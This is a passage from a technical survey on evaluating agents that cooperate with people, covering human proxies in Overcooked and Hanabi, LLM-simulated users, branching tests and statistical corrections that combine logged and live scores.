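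In tests with 60 real people, the agent trained with a clone beat the self-play and population agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was significant overall but smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the rigid agents, which the proxy could not do. In the smallest kitchen, for instance, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear. If that explanation is right, scores with the proxy were too low for agents whose faults people can work around. The comparison between the proxy and human results isn't exact, though, because the team improved the training settings after the human study and reran only the simulations.

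The result also depends partly on which games are analyzed. The 41 discarded recordings included some of people testing the agent's limits. With all 41 added back, the agent trained with a clone still did significantly better than the population agent, but its advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06 instead of 0.01).

### Is human data needed?

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the clone with a population of artificial partners. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random seeds and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to play well with all 96, a method they named *fictitious co-play*. The different seeds produce different conventions, and the early versions stand in for unskilled players.

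In the live study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a shuffled sequence of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with an agent trained with a clone. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). When it was trained without the unskilled partners, its deliveries with a human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and it also did significantly worse with people. One reason may be that people in the study spent much of the time standing still, which agents trained only with experts rarely encounter.

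*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about human data. Its method, GAMMA, trains a model that can produce many different partners. One network summarizes a player's style in a recorded game as 16 numbers. A second network predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Drawing new numbers at the start of each training game creates a partner with a new but consistent style. An ordinary clone without memory tends to blend styles. If half the people in a log use one pot and half use the other, the clone may choose between the pots anew each time.

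The model can learn from human games, artificial ones or both. In the "human-adaptive" version, it learns mostly from artificial games, and a small log of human games is then used to shift the 16 numbers toward those of real players. Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens. The second kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, adds tomatoes to Counter Circuit, and a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table gives average scores for seven of the agents.

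| Training partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | no | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Population trained for variety (MEP) | no | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, learned from the MEP population | no | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone | yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, learned from human games | yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA, human-adaptive | yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |
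| Population trained for incompatible conventions (CoMeDi) | no | 56.9 | 27.1 |

The agent trained with a clone scored much higher than fictitious co-play in both kitchens. But the best agents trained without human data scored much higher than the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit and slightly higher in the other kitchen. Adding human data to the MEP version of GAMMA raised its score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in the other kitchen. The 5-point gain is small enough to be due to chance.

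Each team gave the rival method fewer resources than its supporters had. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen, about a third as much play as Carroll and colleagues had, and used half of it to build the clone that trained their agent. Liang and colleagues built their fictitious co-play population from 8 self-play agents instead of 32. When Strouse and colleagues tested that reduction with a proxy, deliveries fell from 10.6 to 9.1. That loss is too small to explain the poor result by itself, but it could be larger in a harder kitchen.

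The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much human data a team has and how varied its artificial partners are. It also concerns training, but an agent trained without human data can still need a humanlike partner for testing.

### Hanabi proxies that can recover

Three wrong plays end a game of Hanabi, and the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge gives such games a score of 0, so a few mistakes by a clone can lose every point. Dizdarević and colleagues started with plain clones. When playing with their own copies, the two clones for two-player games scored 0 in 11% and 18% of games, and the clones for three-player games scored 0 in 76% and 66%.

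To make the clones more robust, the team let each one practice with copies of itself. Practice alone could have replaced human conventions with private ones, so the training objective also included a penalty for departing from the clone:

loss = (1 − λ) × (ordinary reinforcement learning loss) + λ × D

Here λ is between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the penalty. D measures how far the new policy has moved from the clone in a given situation:

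D = Σ_b clone(b) × log[ clone(b) / new(b) ]

Suppose the clone gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If practice changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.15. If practice instead reduces the second move's probability to 0.001, D rises to 1.46. The proxy can therefore favor the better of two human moves with little penalty, but it receives a large penalty for dropping a move that people often make.

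After this practice, the proxies scored 0 in at most 0.34% of games. Playing with copies of themselves, they averaged 22.6 and 23.0 in two-player games, and 20.9 and 21.2 in three-player games. The human games that the team released average 23.4 with two players and 23.3 with three.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways that the proxies still played like people:

- They paired the proxies with the original clones. The pairs usually either coordinated very well or failed completely, which suggests that they shared conventions but that the clones remained fragile.
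- They tested the proxies on unseen human games. In two-player games, a proxy's most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, and the person's move was among its top four 95% of the time.
- They compared two habits with the human log. When a hint token was available, people in two-player games gave a hint on 47% of turns, compared with 45% and 48% for the proxies. The proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.

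The team keeps the proxies private so that nobody can train on them. Entrants get 3,079 human games to learn from (1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three) and must register before their single run of 1,000 test games. The table shows the initial results. Prediction loss is the average negative log probability assigned to unseen human moves, so lower is better.

| Entrant | Human games used | Two-player score | Two-player prediction loss | Three-player score |
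|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 | 1.33 | – |
| Agent trained with a clone | released games | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| Clone with penalized practice | released games | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | none | 9.91 | – | 14.62 |
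| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | – | 14.38 |
| Clone | released games | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 |
| *For comparison:* agent trained with a clone | full log | 22.59 | 5.00 | 18.80 |
| *For comparison:* the proxies themselves | full log | 22.76 | 0.54 | 20.86 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in 2025, played only 100 games in each setting, so its scores are less certain.

These results also bear on the dispute about human data. Off-belief learning, the best two-player entrant, is a zero-shot coordination method that uses no human data. It beat the agent trained with a clone built from 1,858 games, but an agent trained with a clone built from the full log scored higher than both. That agent had an unusual advantage because its training partner was built from the same games as the proxies.

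### Predicting people and reacting like them

The plain clone predicted human moves better than any other entrant but was the worst teammate. Across the seven two-player entrants with both scores, the rank correlation between how well they predicted human moves and how well they played is about −0.2, similar to that for open-loop scores in driving. Prediction ought to matter more for a proxy, whose purpose is to resemble a person, than for an agent, which can be a good teammate without resembling one.

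But the proxies became slightly worse at predicting human moves as their play improved. Before practice, the two-player clones matched about 66% and 71% of human moves, compared with 63% for both finished proxies. The clone that matched more moves also scored 0 more often. Nobody scored below 13 in the 1,858 released two-player games, so the finished proxies' game scores are much closer to people's than the clones' scores are.

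Prediction tests don't measure how a clone's mistakes affect the rest of a game, because they return to the human record after every move. If the clone wrongly favors playing a dangerous card, it loses a little accuracy, and its next prediction is still tested on the game in which the person played safely. In a real game, the team would lose the card and a life, and the clone would have to continue from there.

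Good results in whole games are weak evidence that a proxy reacts as a person would to a partner with unfamiliar conventions. All the recorded games follow one family of conventions, although players combine them in different ways. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that their proxies can cope with a partner who uses other conventions because each move depends on the whole history of the game. The history makes it possible to detect such a partner, but the proxies had little opportunity to learn what a person would do next, because the log contains no games with such partners and each proxy practiced only with copies of itself.

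Suppose a tested agent uses "red" to mean "discard this card". A person might lose a life, become suspicious and ignore the agent's next few hints. The proxy might keep acting on the hints, or it might recover in a way that works well with its own copies. Either response would be compatible with a 63% match on ordinary games.

Predicting what people do with an AI partner is a better test, because the AI helps create the situations they face. Carroll and colleagues ran this test on the games from their live study. Their clones predicted people's moves reasonably well, and far better than the self-play and population agents did. But each prediction still starts from the real game, so the test can't show whether a clone's errors would build up. The same clones had scored poorly when paired with copies of themselves in two of the kitchens.

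Dizdarević and colleagues say that the final validation must involve people, and they propose comparing how well people do with a proxy and with another person. This would show whether a proxy is a convincing teammate for someone who plays normally. In the challenge, however, proxies must respond to unfamiliar agents, so a more relevant comparison would pair the same agents with proxies and with people.

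### Language models as users

Evaluators also use human proxies for conversation. The reactive user in *TurnFlow*, for example, follows fixed rules for its moves and uses a language model for its words. Other simulated users use a language model for both.

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, fine-tuned small language models on 87,677 technical support chats to imitate the customers. They then trained a classifier to tell simulated text from real text, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 78% of the time when their best customer model for whole conversations wrote one turn of a real chat, and 98% of the time when that model wrote entire conversations, playing both the customer and the assistant. Small departures from human behavior may have built up over the conversation, although longer text also gives the classifier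 more evidence.

Human judges who compared pairs of conversations rated the model's almost as realistic as the real ones. They found conversations by GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model given only a description of the customer, much less realistic. But when GPT-4o mini acted as the judge, it rated its own simulated customers as more coherent than real people. A simulator can therefore convince human readers while differing systematically from real users, and an AI judge may score less realistic conversations higher.

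Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, measured what those differences are. Their framework, RealSim, starts from about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots in 16 areas, including health, travel and job applications. For each one, a simulated user receives a description of the same task and talks to GPT-4o mini. The framework then compares the two sets of conversations on eight features:

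- what users want at each turn
- the feedback they give
- their emotions
- what they reveal about themselves
- what they seem to know
- how much they write
- their style
- their language errors

For categorical features such as feedback, Liu and colleagues use the *total variation distance*, the share of simulated labels that would have to change for the simulated proportions to match the real ones. If 10% of real turns and 40% of simulated turns contained praise, and the rest contained no feedback, the distance would be 30%.

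| User | Words per conversation | Language error rate | Distance from real feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 9.2 | – |
| UserLM, trained on real users' messages | 90 | 10.8 | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, told to act as a human user | 418 | 2.1 | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2, told to act as a human user | 659 | 9.9 | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.2, given a detailed character | 2,102 | 6.5 | 27.3% |
| Gemma 3, told to act as a human user | 309 | 2.0 | 27.6% |

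The simulated users generally praised the chatbot more and volunteered more personal details and context, and most made fewer language errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users cause less friction, so tests that rely on them may be too optimistic. Giving a model a detailed character made it less realistic in some ways, because it kept mentioning facts about that character.

Some of the extra praise might be deserved, because the real users had been talking to other chatbots, some of which may have been worse than GPT-4o mini. But this can't explain most of it, since UserLM also talked to GPT-4o mini and gave feedback much like that of real people. UserLM did have the advantage of being trained on one of the two collections the real conversations came from.

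The claim about optimistic tests is an inference, because Liu and colleagues compared users, not chatbots' scores with those users. Simulated users who explain their needs well should raise a chatbot's score. But a simulated user who writes 2,102 words may also make requests that few real people would, which could lower the score.

### Simulated users who accept bad work

A simulated user's most damaging fault is reacting the same way to good and bad work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the logo and banner as image files, while another only wrote instructions for making them with a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

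Other simulated users helped too much. A real user who had asked for a Windows program complained that it was not updating, but the simulated version found the programming mistake and told the agent which lines to change. One simulator produced messages containing code about three and a half times as often as real users did. An agent that can't find its own mistakes would look better with a simulated user who finds them than with the real person.

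Zhou and colleagues tested whether existing quality checks catch such faults. They introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal and favoring one agent. They compared each faulty conversation with a normal one that had the same starting point and agent. Of the four sets of checks they tested, two caught six of the ten faults, one caught five and one caught none. All four missed the favoritism toward one agent, even though that favoritism changed the agents' scores and ranks.

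The team's own checks caught all ten faults, but the team had also chosen the faults and counted one as caught if any of the measures responded to it. The checks were also poor at separating individual faulty conversations from normal simulated ones. With a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the faulty conversations, the best measure kept only 10% of the normal ones.

Even a poor simulator might be useful if its errors affected every condition equally. Wang and Hu (2026) examined this in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, using an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The published results give the share of people who relied on the AI for each combination of five subjects and three levels of expressed certainty. The most accurate simulated users missed these shares by an average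 of 22.5 percentage points. Another model's simulated users missed by 30.9 points but ranked the 15 conditions in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

Most of that order came from the obvious effect of certainty. For the smaller differences between subjects, the most accurate model had an average error of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming no difference. The tests used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. But developers usually compare similar agents, and a simulator that correctly separates very different conditions may still be useless for such close comparisons.

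### Ranking the same agents with proxies and people

An evaluator who only wants to choose the best agent needs a correct ranking, even if the scores are wrong. Zhou and colleagues ranked nine agents with each of six simulated users, and compared each ranking with one from about 1,000 real sessions per agent. For both simulated and real users, an AI judge labeled the users' reactions, and an agent gained points for acceptance and lost them for corrections and rejections. The table scores each simulated user out of 100 on how well its ranking agreed with the one from real users, how closely it resembled real users as a group, and how faithfully it kept to one real person's goals and manner.

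| Simulated user | Ranking agreement | Group resemblance | Individual resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| User profile, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| User profile, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| User profile, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulated user, with a rank agreement of 0.67, put about 30 of them in the right order. The Sonnet 5 user, which resembled real users most closely as a group, got about 26 right. Guessing would get 18 right on average. Group resemblance and ranking agreement are almost unrelated in this table, though six simulators are too few to establish a pattern.

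People may have brought harder tasks to some agents, which could skew the ranking from real users. If the AI judge misread real and simulated reactions in the same way, the two rankings could agree more closely than they should.

The Overcooked studies compare fewer agents but use scores from the game itself. In Carroll and colleagues' study, the agent trained with a clone came first with both the proxy and people. The live study had only three agents, so picking at random would have given the same winner one time in three. Strouse and colleagues found that three of their agents ranked in the same order with a proxy as with people: fictitious co-play first, then the agent trained with a clone, then self-play. However, they used artificial partners to decide which agents to take to the live study, so they were unlikely to test an agent that did badly with those partners but would have done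 well with people.

In Liang and colleagues' tests, agents trained with GAMMA scored higher with the proxy than agents trained the ordinary way, for each of the three artificial populations used in training. The GAMMA agents also scored higher with people for all three populations in both kitchens, although one of those six differences was not significant. None of these agents had learned from human data.

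The proxy was much less helpful for agents trained on human data. In Counter Circuit, the human-adaptive agent scored no higher with the proxy than the agent trained with a clone, but with people it scored 91.1 and the clone-trained agent scored 53.5. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the clone-trained agent having learned to exploit clones, and they did not use the proxy to assess agents trained on human data. The proxy test and the final live study may not have used exactly the same agents, but human-adaptive agents were also at least 20 points ahead in that kitchen in an earlier round with people.

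## Checks that show how far a logged score can be trusted

A high logged score is good evidence of live skill only if four premises are true:

1. **Overlap:** the log contains the kinds of things the tested agent would do.
2. **Correct reactions:** the partner in the test responds to those actions as the recorded people would have.
3. **Stable behavior:** people would treat the tested agent as they treated the logged teammate.
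4. **Representative partners:** the people in the log resemble the people the agent will work with.

The logged score will be close to the live score if all four hold and the log is large enough to average out chance variation. If any of the four fails, the score might still be right by accident, but an evaluator has no reason to rely on it.

| Premise | Checks an evaluator can run on a log | What no log can show |
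|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Time of first departure, distance from the log, average weight, effective sample size | Whether the players used signals that nobody recorded |
| Correct reactions | Swapped recordings, planted faults, agreement case by case | How people react to things no logged teammate did |
| Stable behavior | Comparing reactions to different logged teammates | How people react to the tested agent |
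| Representative partners | Comparing scores between groups of people | Who the future partners will be |

Overlap is the only premise that a complete log is enough to confirm or rule out. No log can be used to test the last two premises where testing matters most, because logs contain neither the tested agent nor its future partners.

### When the agent leaves the log

The departure bound uses the chance that the agent ever does something the logged teammate didn't. Knowing when this first happens is more informative. The probability that the agent is still following a recording after t timesteps is the product of the probabilities it gives to the first t logged actions.

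If the agent matches the logged teammate's action with probability 0.95 at each timestep, about half of the replays have diverged from the log by timestep 14. An Overcooked soup takes 20 timesteps to cook, so most of these replays diverge before the team can earn any points. With a match probability of 0.99, half have diverged by timestep 69. An evaluator can report the timestep by which half the replays have diverged, along with the share of points earned before it. Points earned later may depend on reactions that the log doesn't contain.

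Exact matching is a harsh standard, since a cook who pauses for one timestep has departed from the log but may not have affected anyone. A distance from the log is often more useful, and *AETHER* shows how to choose a limit. Its simulator rebuilds streets from camera and laser recordings, and the rebuilt images get worse as the tested car moves away from the recorded path. For each sideways distance δ, the test measures how well a planner still detects other road users:

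retention(δ) = detection accuracy at distance δ / detection accuracy on the recorded path

The limit is the largest distance up to which retention never falls below 90%. The planner UniAD keeps at least 94% of its accuracy out to 3 meters, so its limit is 3 meters. VAD keeps 96% at 2 meters but only 88% at 3, so its limit is 2. A timestep is *trusted* if the car is within this distance and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded one.

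Overall, 78% of timesteps were trusted, but only 64% of at-fault collisions in reactive traffic happened in trusted timesteps. For VAD, the figures were 82% and 51%. Almost half of VAD's at-fault collisions happened in untrusted timesteps, where poor images may have caused them, although a planner that is driving badly is also more likely to be far from the recorded path. Two of the four planners used UniAD's limit instead of one calibrated for them, so their figures are less reliable.

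This flag checks only the images, so it can mark a timestep as trusted even if the driver behind reacts in a way no real driver would. A cooking log would need a flag based on reactions. An evaluator could take pairs of similar moments from different recordings and check how often the two partners made the same next move. Suppose the partners' moves match 60% of the time when the logged teammates are on the same square, and at least 54% of the time when they are up to two squares apart. Since 54% is 0.9 times 60%, the same 0.9 threshold would let the evaluator trust a replayed partner's next move while the tested agent is within two squares of the logged teammate's position. The distance should also account for what the cooks are carrying and what is in the pots.

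### An interval for missing overlap

Reweighting needs two checks. The effective sample size shows how noisy the estimate is. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the effective sample size is 20, the standard error is roughly 0.4 / √20, or 0.09, however many recordings the log contains. The average weight shows how much of the agent's behavior the log covers. In a large log, an average weight of 0.7 means 30% of the agent's episodes would include something the logged teammate never did.

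An evaluator can count those uncovered episodes once as total failures and once as total successes:

lower limit = plain estimate + uncovered share × worst possible return

upper limit = plain estimate + uncovered share × best possible return

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) use this split in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They relate the resulting interval to the Manski bounds, a standard way to find the range in which an unknown average could lie when some outcomes are missing.

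In game 2, the agent that always goes to pot A but signals only half the time has an average weight of 0.5 and a plain estimate of 0.4. Without a signal, the team earns 0 or 1, so the lower limit is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 and the upper limit is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. The live score, 0.65, is inside this interval. An agent that signals 90% of the time has a live score of 0.77 and a much narrower interval, from 0.72 to 0.82.

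More recordings won't narrow these intervals, because their width comes from behavior that the log lacks. Both intervals include 0.8, the score of an agent that always signals, so we can't tell from the log which of the three agents is best.

Khan and colleagues get narrower intervals by assuming that similar situations have similar results. Suppose a robot hands over a tool 50 centimeters from the person in 20% of episodes, but the log covers only distances up to 40 centimeters. The covered episodes contribute 0.72 to the score, so the basic interval runs from 0.72 to 0.92. Suppose also that handovers at 40 centimeters succeed 90% of the time, and that the success rate can't change by more than 2 percentage points per centimeter. The success rate at 50 centimeters is then at least 70%, which raises the lower limit to 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86.

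The log can't confirm the figure of 2 points per centimeter beyond 40 centimeters, so Khan and colleagues recommend trying several values. The assumption makes sense for distances but much less for conventions, because a hint that means "play this card" to one player can mean "discard it" to another, with no meaning in between.

These intervals are most useful for short tasks. In a 400-timestep game, nearly every episode is uncovered, so the interval includes almost every possible score. A small log also makes it hard to tell whether the teammate never takes an action or only takes it rarely.

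### Testing the partner's reactions

An evaluator can check whether a replay favors the agent that produced the recording by swapping recordings. The tested agent first receives partner turns from its own earlier episodes, then turns from another agent's episodes in the same scenarios. Changes in the first test show how much results vary by chance, and any additional changes in the second show the other agent's influence. In *TurnFlow*, verdicts changed far more often in the second test, but it covered only scenarios where the two models had different results. Estimating the error rate for a whole test would also require the scenarios where they agreed.

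A new agent has no earlier episodes with partners, but the evaluator can still replay recordings made with several different teammates and check how much the agent's score depends on the teammate.

The same approach works for reactive partners. *AETHER* replaced its usual traffic with a few cars that follow a simple braking rule. This changed whether a collision happened in 52% of UniAD's episodes, while running the same test twice changed the outcome in 5%. The replacement also reduced the number of cars, so the difference isn't due only to how the cars react.

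To test whether checks on a proxy would detect a serious fault, Zhou and colleagues measured how often a normal conversation scored higher than its deliberately faulty counterpart, counting ties as half. A result of 50% means the check does no better than chance at distinguishing them. The same test could be run on a cooking proxy, for example by making it always step aside and seeing whether its score for predicting human moves gets worse.

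Some faults are much easier to find in a group of conversations than in a single one. One generous reply from a simulated user could come from a generous person, but a pattern of generosity toward one agent is hard to explain that way. Zhou and colleagues set a threshold that accepted only 5% of the groups in which the simulated user favored a particular agent. Their best measure still accepted 98% of the normal groups, while the best measure from earlier work accepted 10%.

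Matching the overall success rate is a weak test of a proxy. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares simulated users with real ones, who succeeded on 61% of attempts at a benchmark of customer-service tasks. A simulator could match that rate by succeeding on a random 61% of tasks, but it would agree with the real results on only about 52% of them (0.61² + 0.39²). The paper also checks whether the same cases fail, and for the same reasons. It finds that a persona can make a simulated user behave more like a person but get results less like those of real users, because the persona can also change how difficult the task is or how cooperative the user is.

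### Agents that ignore their partner

Even if all four premises hold, a high score may have little to do with cooperation. A good cook can earn most of the points alone, and the logged score will then correctly predict that the team does well. Control agents help separate the agent's contribution from the partner's.

One control replaces the tested agent with an agent that does nothing. If the team earns 100 points with this control and 120 with the tested agent, most of the score comes from the partner. Another control uses the tested agent but shows it the partner from an unrelated recording instead of its actual partner. The agent keeps its cooking skill and loses only the information it needs to coordinate, so if its score barely falls, the test doesn't require it to pay attention to its partner.

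*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by the Interactive Agents Team at the AI company DeepMind, evaluates agents that follow instructions and answer questions in a simulated house. One agent, included as a control, can't see. It answered questions reasonably well, probably by guessing common answers, but failed almost completely at following instructions. A good score on the questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent can see what its partner is talking about.

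The convention gap can serve a similar purpose in Hanabi. Fukushima and colleagues calculated it for five levels of agents trained with off-belief learning. The lowest level takes a partner's actions almost literally, and each higher level infers more from them. The gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at the lowest level to 21.7 at the highest. The higher levels made plays that looked riskier based on the literal information, but failed less often than the lowest level.

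A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because an agent that plays only safe cards has no gap with any partner, however informative the hints are.

### Branching from a recording

Replay becomes unreliable after the agent leaves the log. *Branching* deals with this by choosing the moment when the agent takes over and judging only what happens soon afterwards. The DeepMind team's Standardised Test Suite is the main example. Its recordings show two people in the simulated house. One, the setter, gives an instruction or asks a question, and the other, the solver, responds. The tested agent replaces the solver:

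1. The evaluator picks a recorded scenario, such as a request to take a ball from a shelf.
2. The simulator replays the lead-up. The agent sees what the recorded solver saw and has to take the same actions.
3. At a chosen moment, often just after the instruction, the agent takes control for a fixed time.
4. People watch a video of the result and mark the first success or failure.

The suite contains 160 scenarios in 16 categories. Each agent attempts every scenario ten times, and its score is the share of attempts that succeed.

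The team compared the branching score with live tests in which people gave the agents instructions and judged the results. The rank correlation with the live results was 0.81 for branching, 0.64 for a set of scripted tasks and 0.46 for the probability the agents assigned to recorded human actions. This last measure is a form of open-loop scoring. Live testing took about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, and branching took less than a sixth of the human time.

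The reported significance levels imply that the comparison included about 20 agents, so the true correlation for branching could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.93. The agents also varied widely in ability, so branching would probably be less reliable for choosing between two good agents.

Branching has one advantage over live testing: every agent gets the same tasks. In the live tests, people gave somewhat easier instructions to less capable agents, which made those agents look better than they were.

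The main weakness of branching is that the setter does nothing after the agent takes over, so the agent can't be tested on handing the setter an object or asking what an instruction meant. A solver can often finish a task in the Playhouse, the simulated house, without further help, which may be why branching agrees with live tests there. It might agree much less in a shared kitchen. The team suggests having another trained agent play the setter after the takeover, but its reactions would need the same checks as any other proxy's. Branching also requires restoring the exact situation at the takeover, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

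The lead-up can also influence the result, as it did when *TurnFlow* graded only a model's last reply. An evaluator can reduce this influence by using lead-ups from several teammates and letting the agent take over early in some scenarios.

The same team used branching again in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), this time with 162 scenarios from sessions in which people had tried to find instructions that an agent would struggle with. An agent trained with human feedback did better than one that only imitated people, both in the branching test and live, where it succeeded 89% of the time. Other agents, trained on scripted tasks, did well on those tasks but badly in the branching test.

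These results support using branching to catch agents that have only learned the test tasks. But because the scenarios were deliberately hard, the branching score isn't an estimate of how often an agent would succeed in normal use.

### Checks on the people

If a log includes several teammates, an evaluator can partly test whether people's behavior is stable across them. The evaluator fits one model that predicts the human partner's next move from the history, and another that also uses the teammate's identity. If adding the identity improves predictions for unseen games, people may be reacting to who the teammate is as well as what it does, or to something missing from the log, such as a conversation. If it doesn't improve them, people probably treat the logged teammates alike, but they might still treat the tested agent differently.

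A direct test needs live participants. The evaluator randomly assigns them to the logged teammate or the tested agent, has the teammate and the agent play the same scripted opening, and compares what the participants do next.

The evaluator can check whether the logged partners are representative by calculating the score separately for different groups, such as beginners and regular players. Suppose an agent scores 0.85 with regulars and 0.60 with beginners. A log made up of 80% regulars gives 0.80, but if 80% of the agent's future partners are beginners, the live score will be closer to 0.65. The evaluator should also count people rather than episodes, because 40 games by two people contain little information about anyone else. Similar scores across groups are reassuring only about the kinds of people in the log.

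### Correcting a log with a small live study

A few live tests can correct a large logged evaluation. The evaluator runs the logged test on m scenarios. In n other scenarios, the agent takes both the logged test and a live one. The corrected score is

average logged score in the m scenarios + average of (live − logged) in the n scenarios

Suppose an agent averages 0.70 on the log over 1,000 scenarios. In 50 other scenarios, it averages 0.80 live and 0.68 on the log. Adding the difference of 0.12 to 0.70 gives a corrected estimate of 0.82. Even if the logged test is badly biased, this estimate need not be, because the correction removes the bias found by comparing live and logged scores.

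The correction also adds noise. If the scenarios are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Var(logged) / m + Var(live − logged) / n

If both kinds of score have a variance of 0.16 and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 0.32 × (1 − ρ). With 1,000 logged scenarios, 50 live ones and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is

√(0.16 / 1,000 + 0.064 / 50) = 0.038

The 50 live tests alone would give a standard error of √(0.16 / 50) = 0.057, and getting it down to 0.038 without the log would take about 111 tests. But with a correlation of 0.3, the corrected score has a standard error of 0.068, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the log. In this example, using the log lowers the standard error only if the correlation is above about 0.53.

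This is a form of an older statistical technique called *control variates*, which uses a cheap measurement to reduce the noise in an expensive one. If the live scenarios happened to be easy, the agent's logged scores in them will probably be high too, and the evaluator can adjust for that. The general version lets the evaluator choose how much to rely on the log:

average live score + λ × (logged average in the m scenarios − logged average in the n scenarios)

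Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves the log out. When both scores have the same variance, the best λ is ρ / (1 + n/m).

| Correlation | Standard error, simple correction | Standard error, best λ | Live tests needed for the same precision as best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 66 |
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 55 |
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 50 |

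With the best λ, using the log can't make the estimate worse, but it hardly helps when the correlation is weak. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the data, which adds a little error.

*Prediction-powered inference* applies the same idea to predictions from a model. For instance, astronomers can have a program classify a huge number of galaxies, then use a small set that people have labeled to correct the program's average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses it to evaluate robots that pick up objects, with a matching simulated trial for each real one.

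With 60 real trials and a correlation of 0.72, adding as many as 700 simulated trials cut the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. With a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. In a third test, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations didn't help. The formula above gives a larger reduction at 0.72, but it assumes equal variances, and Badithela and colleagues used cautious intervals that remain valid in small samples. They warn that ordinary control-variate intervals can be too narrow when there are few real trials.

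In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a model on data from simulators and older versions of a system to predict real results. They then correct its predictions with separate real tests of the current version. In driving and robot experiments, this reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, about as much as running 62% more real tests would.

These experiments don't involve cooperation with people, where high correlations may be harder to get. Two people can respond differently to the same agent in the same kitchen, so even a perfect proxy can't predict every live result. Averaging several logged runs of each scenario reduces noise in the logged scores but not in the live results. The live results are also less independent when each participant plays several scenarios, so 50 games by ten people give less information than 50 games by 50 people.

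The live tests account for missing overlap, wrong reactions and changes in how people behave, even if the evaluator doesn't know which one caused the error. The live participants still have to be representative of the agent's future partners, and the scenarios in the live and logged tests have to come from the same mix of tasks.

Each new agent needs its own live tests. In game 2, the correction is 0 for the agent that signals and goes to A, but −0.4 for the silent agent that goes to A. A developer who tested the signaling agent live and reused its correction for the silent one would report a score of 0.9 instead of 0.5.
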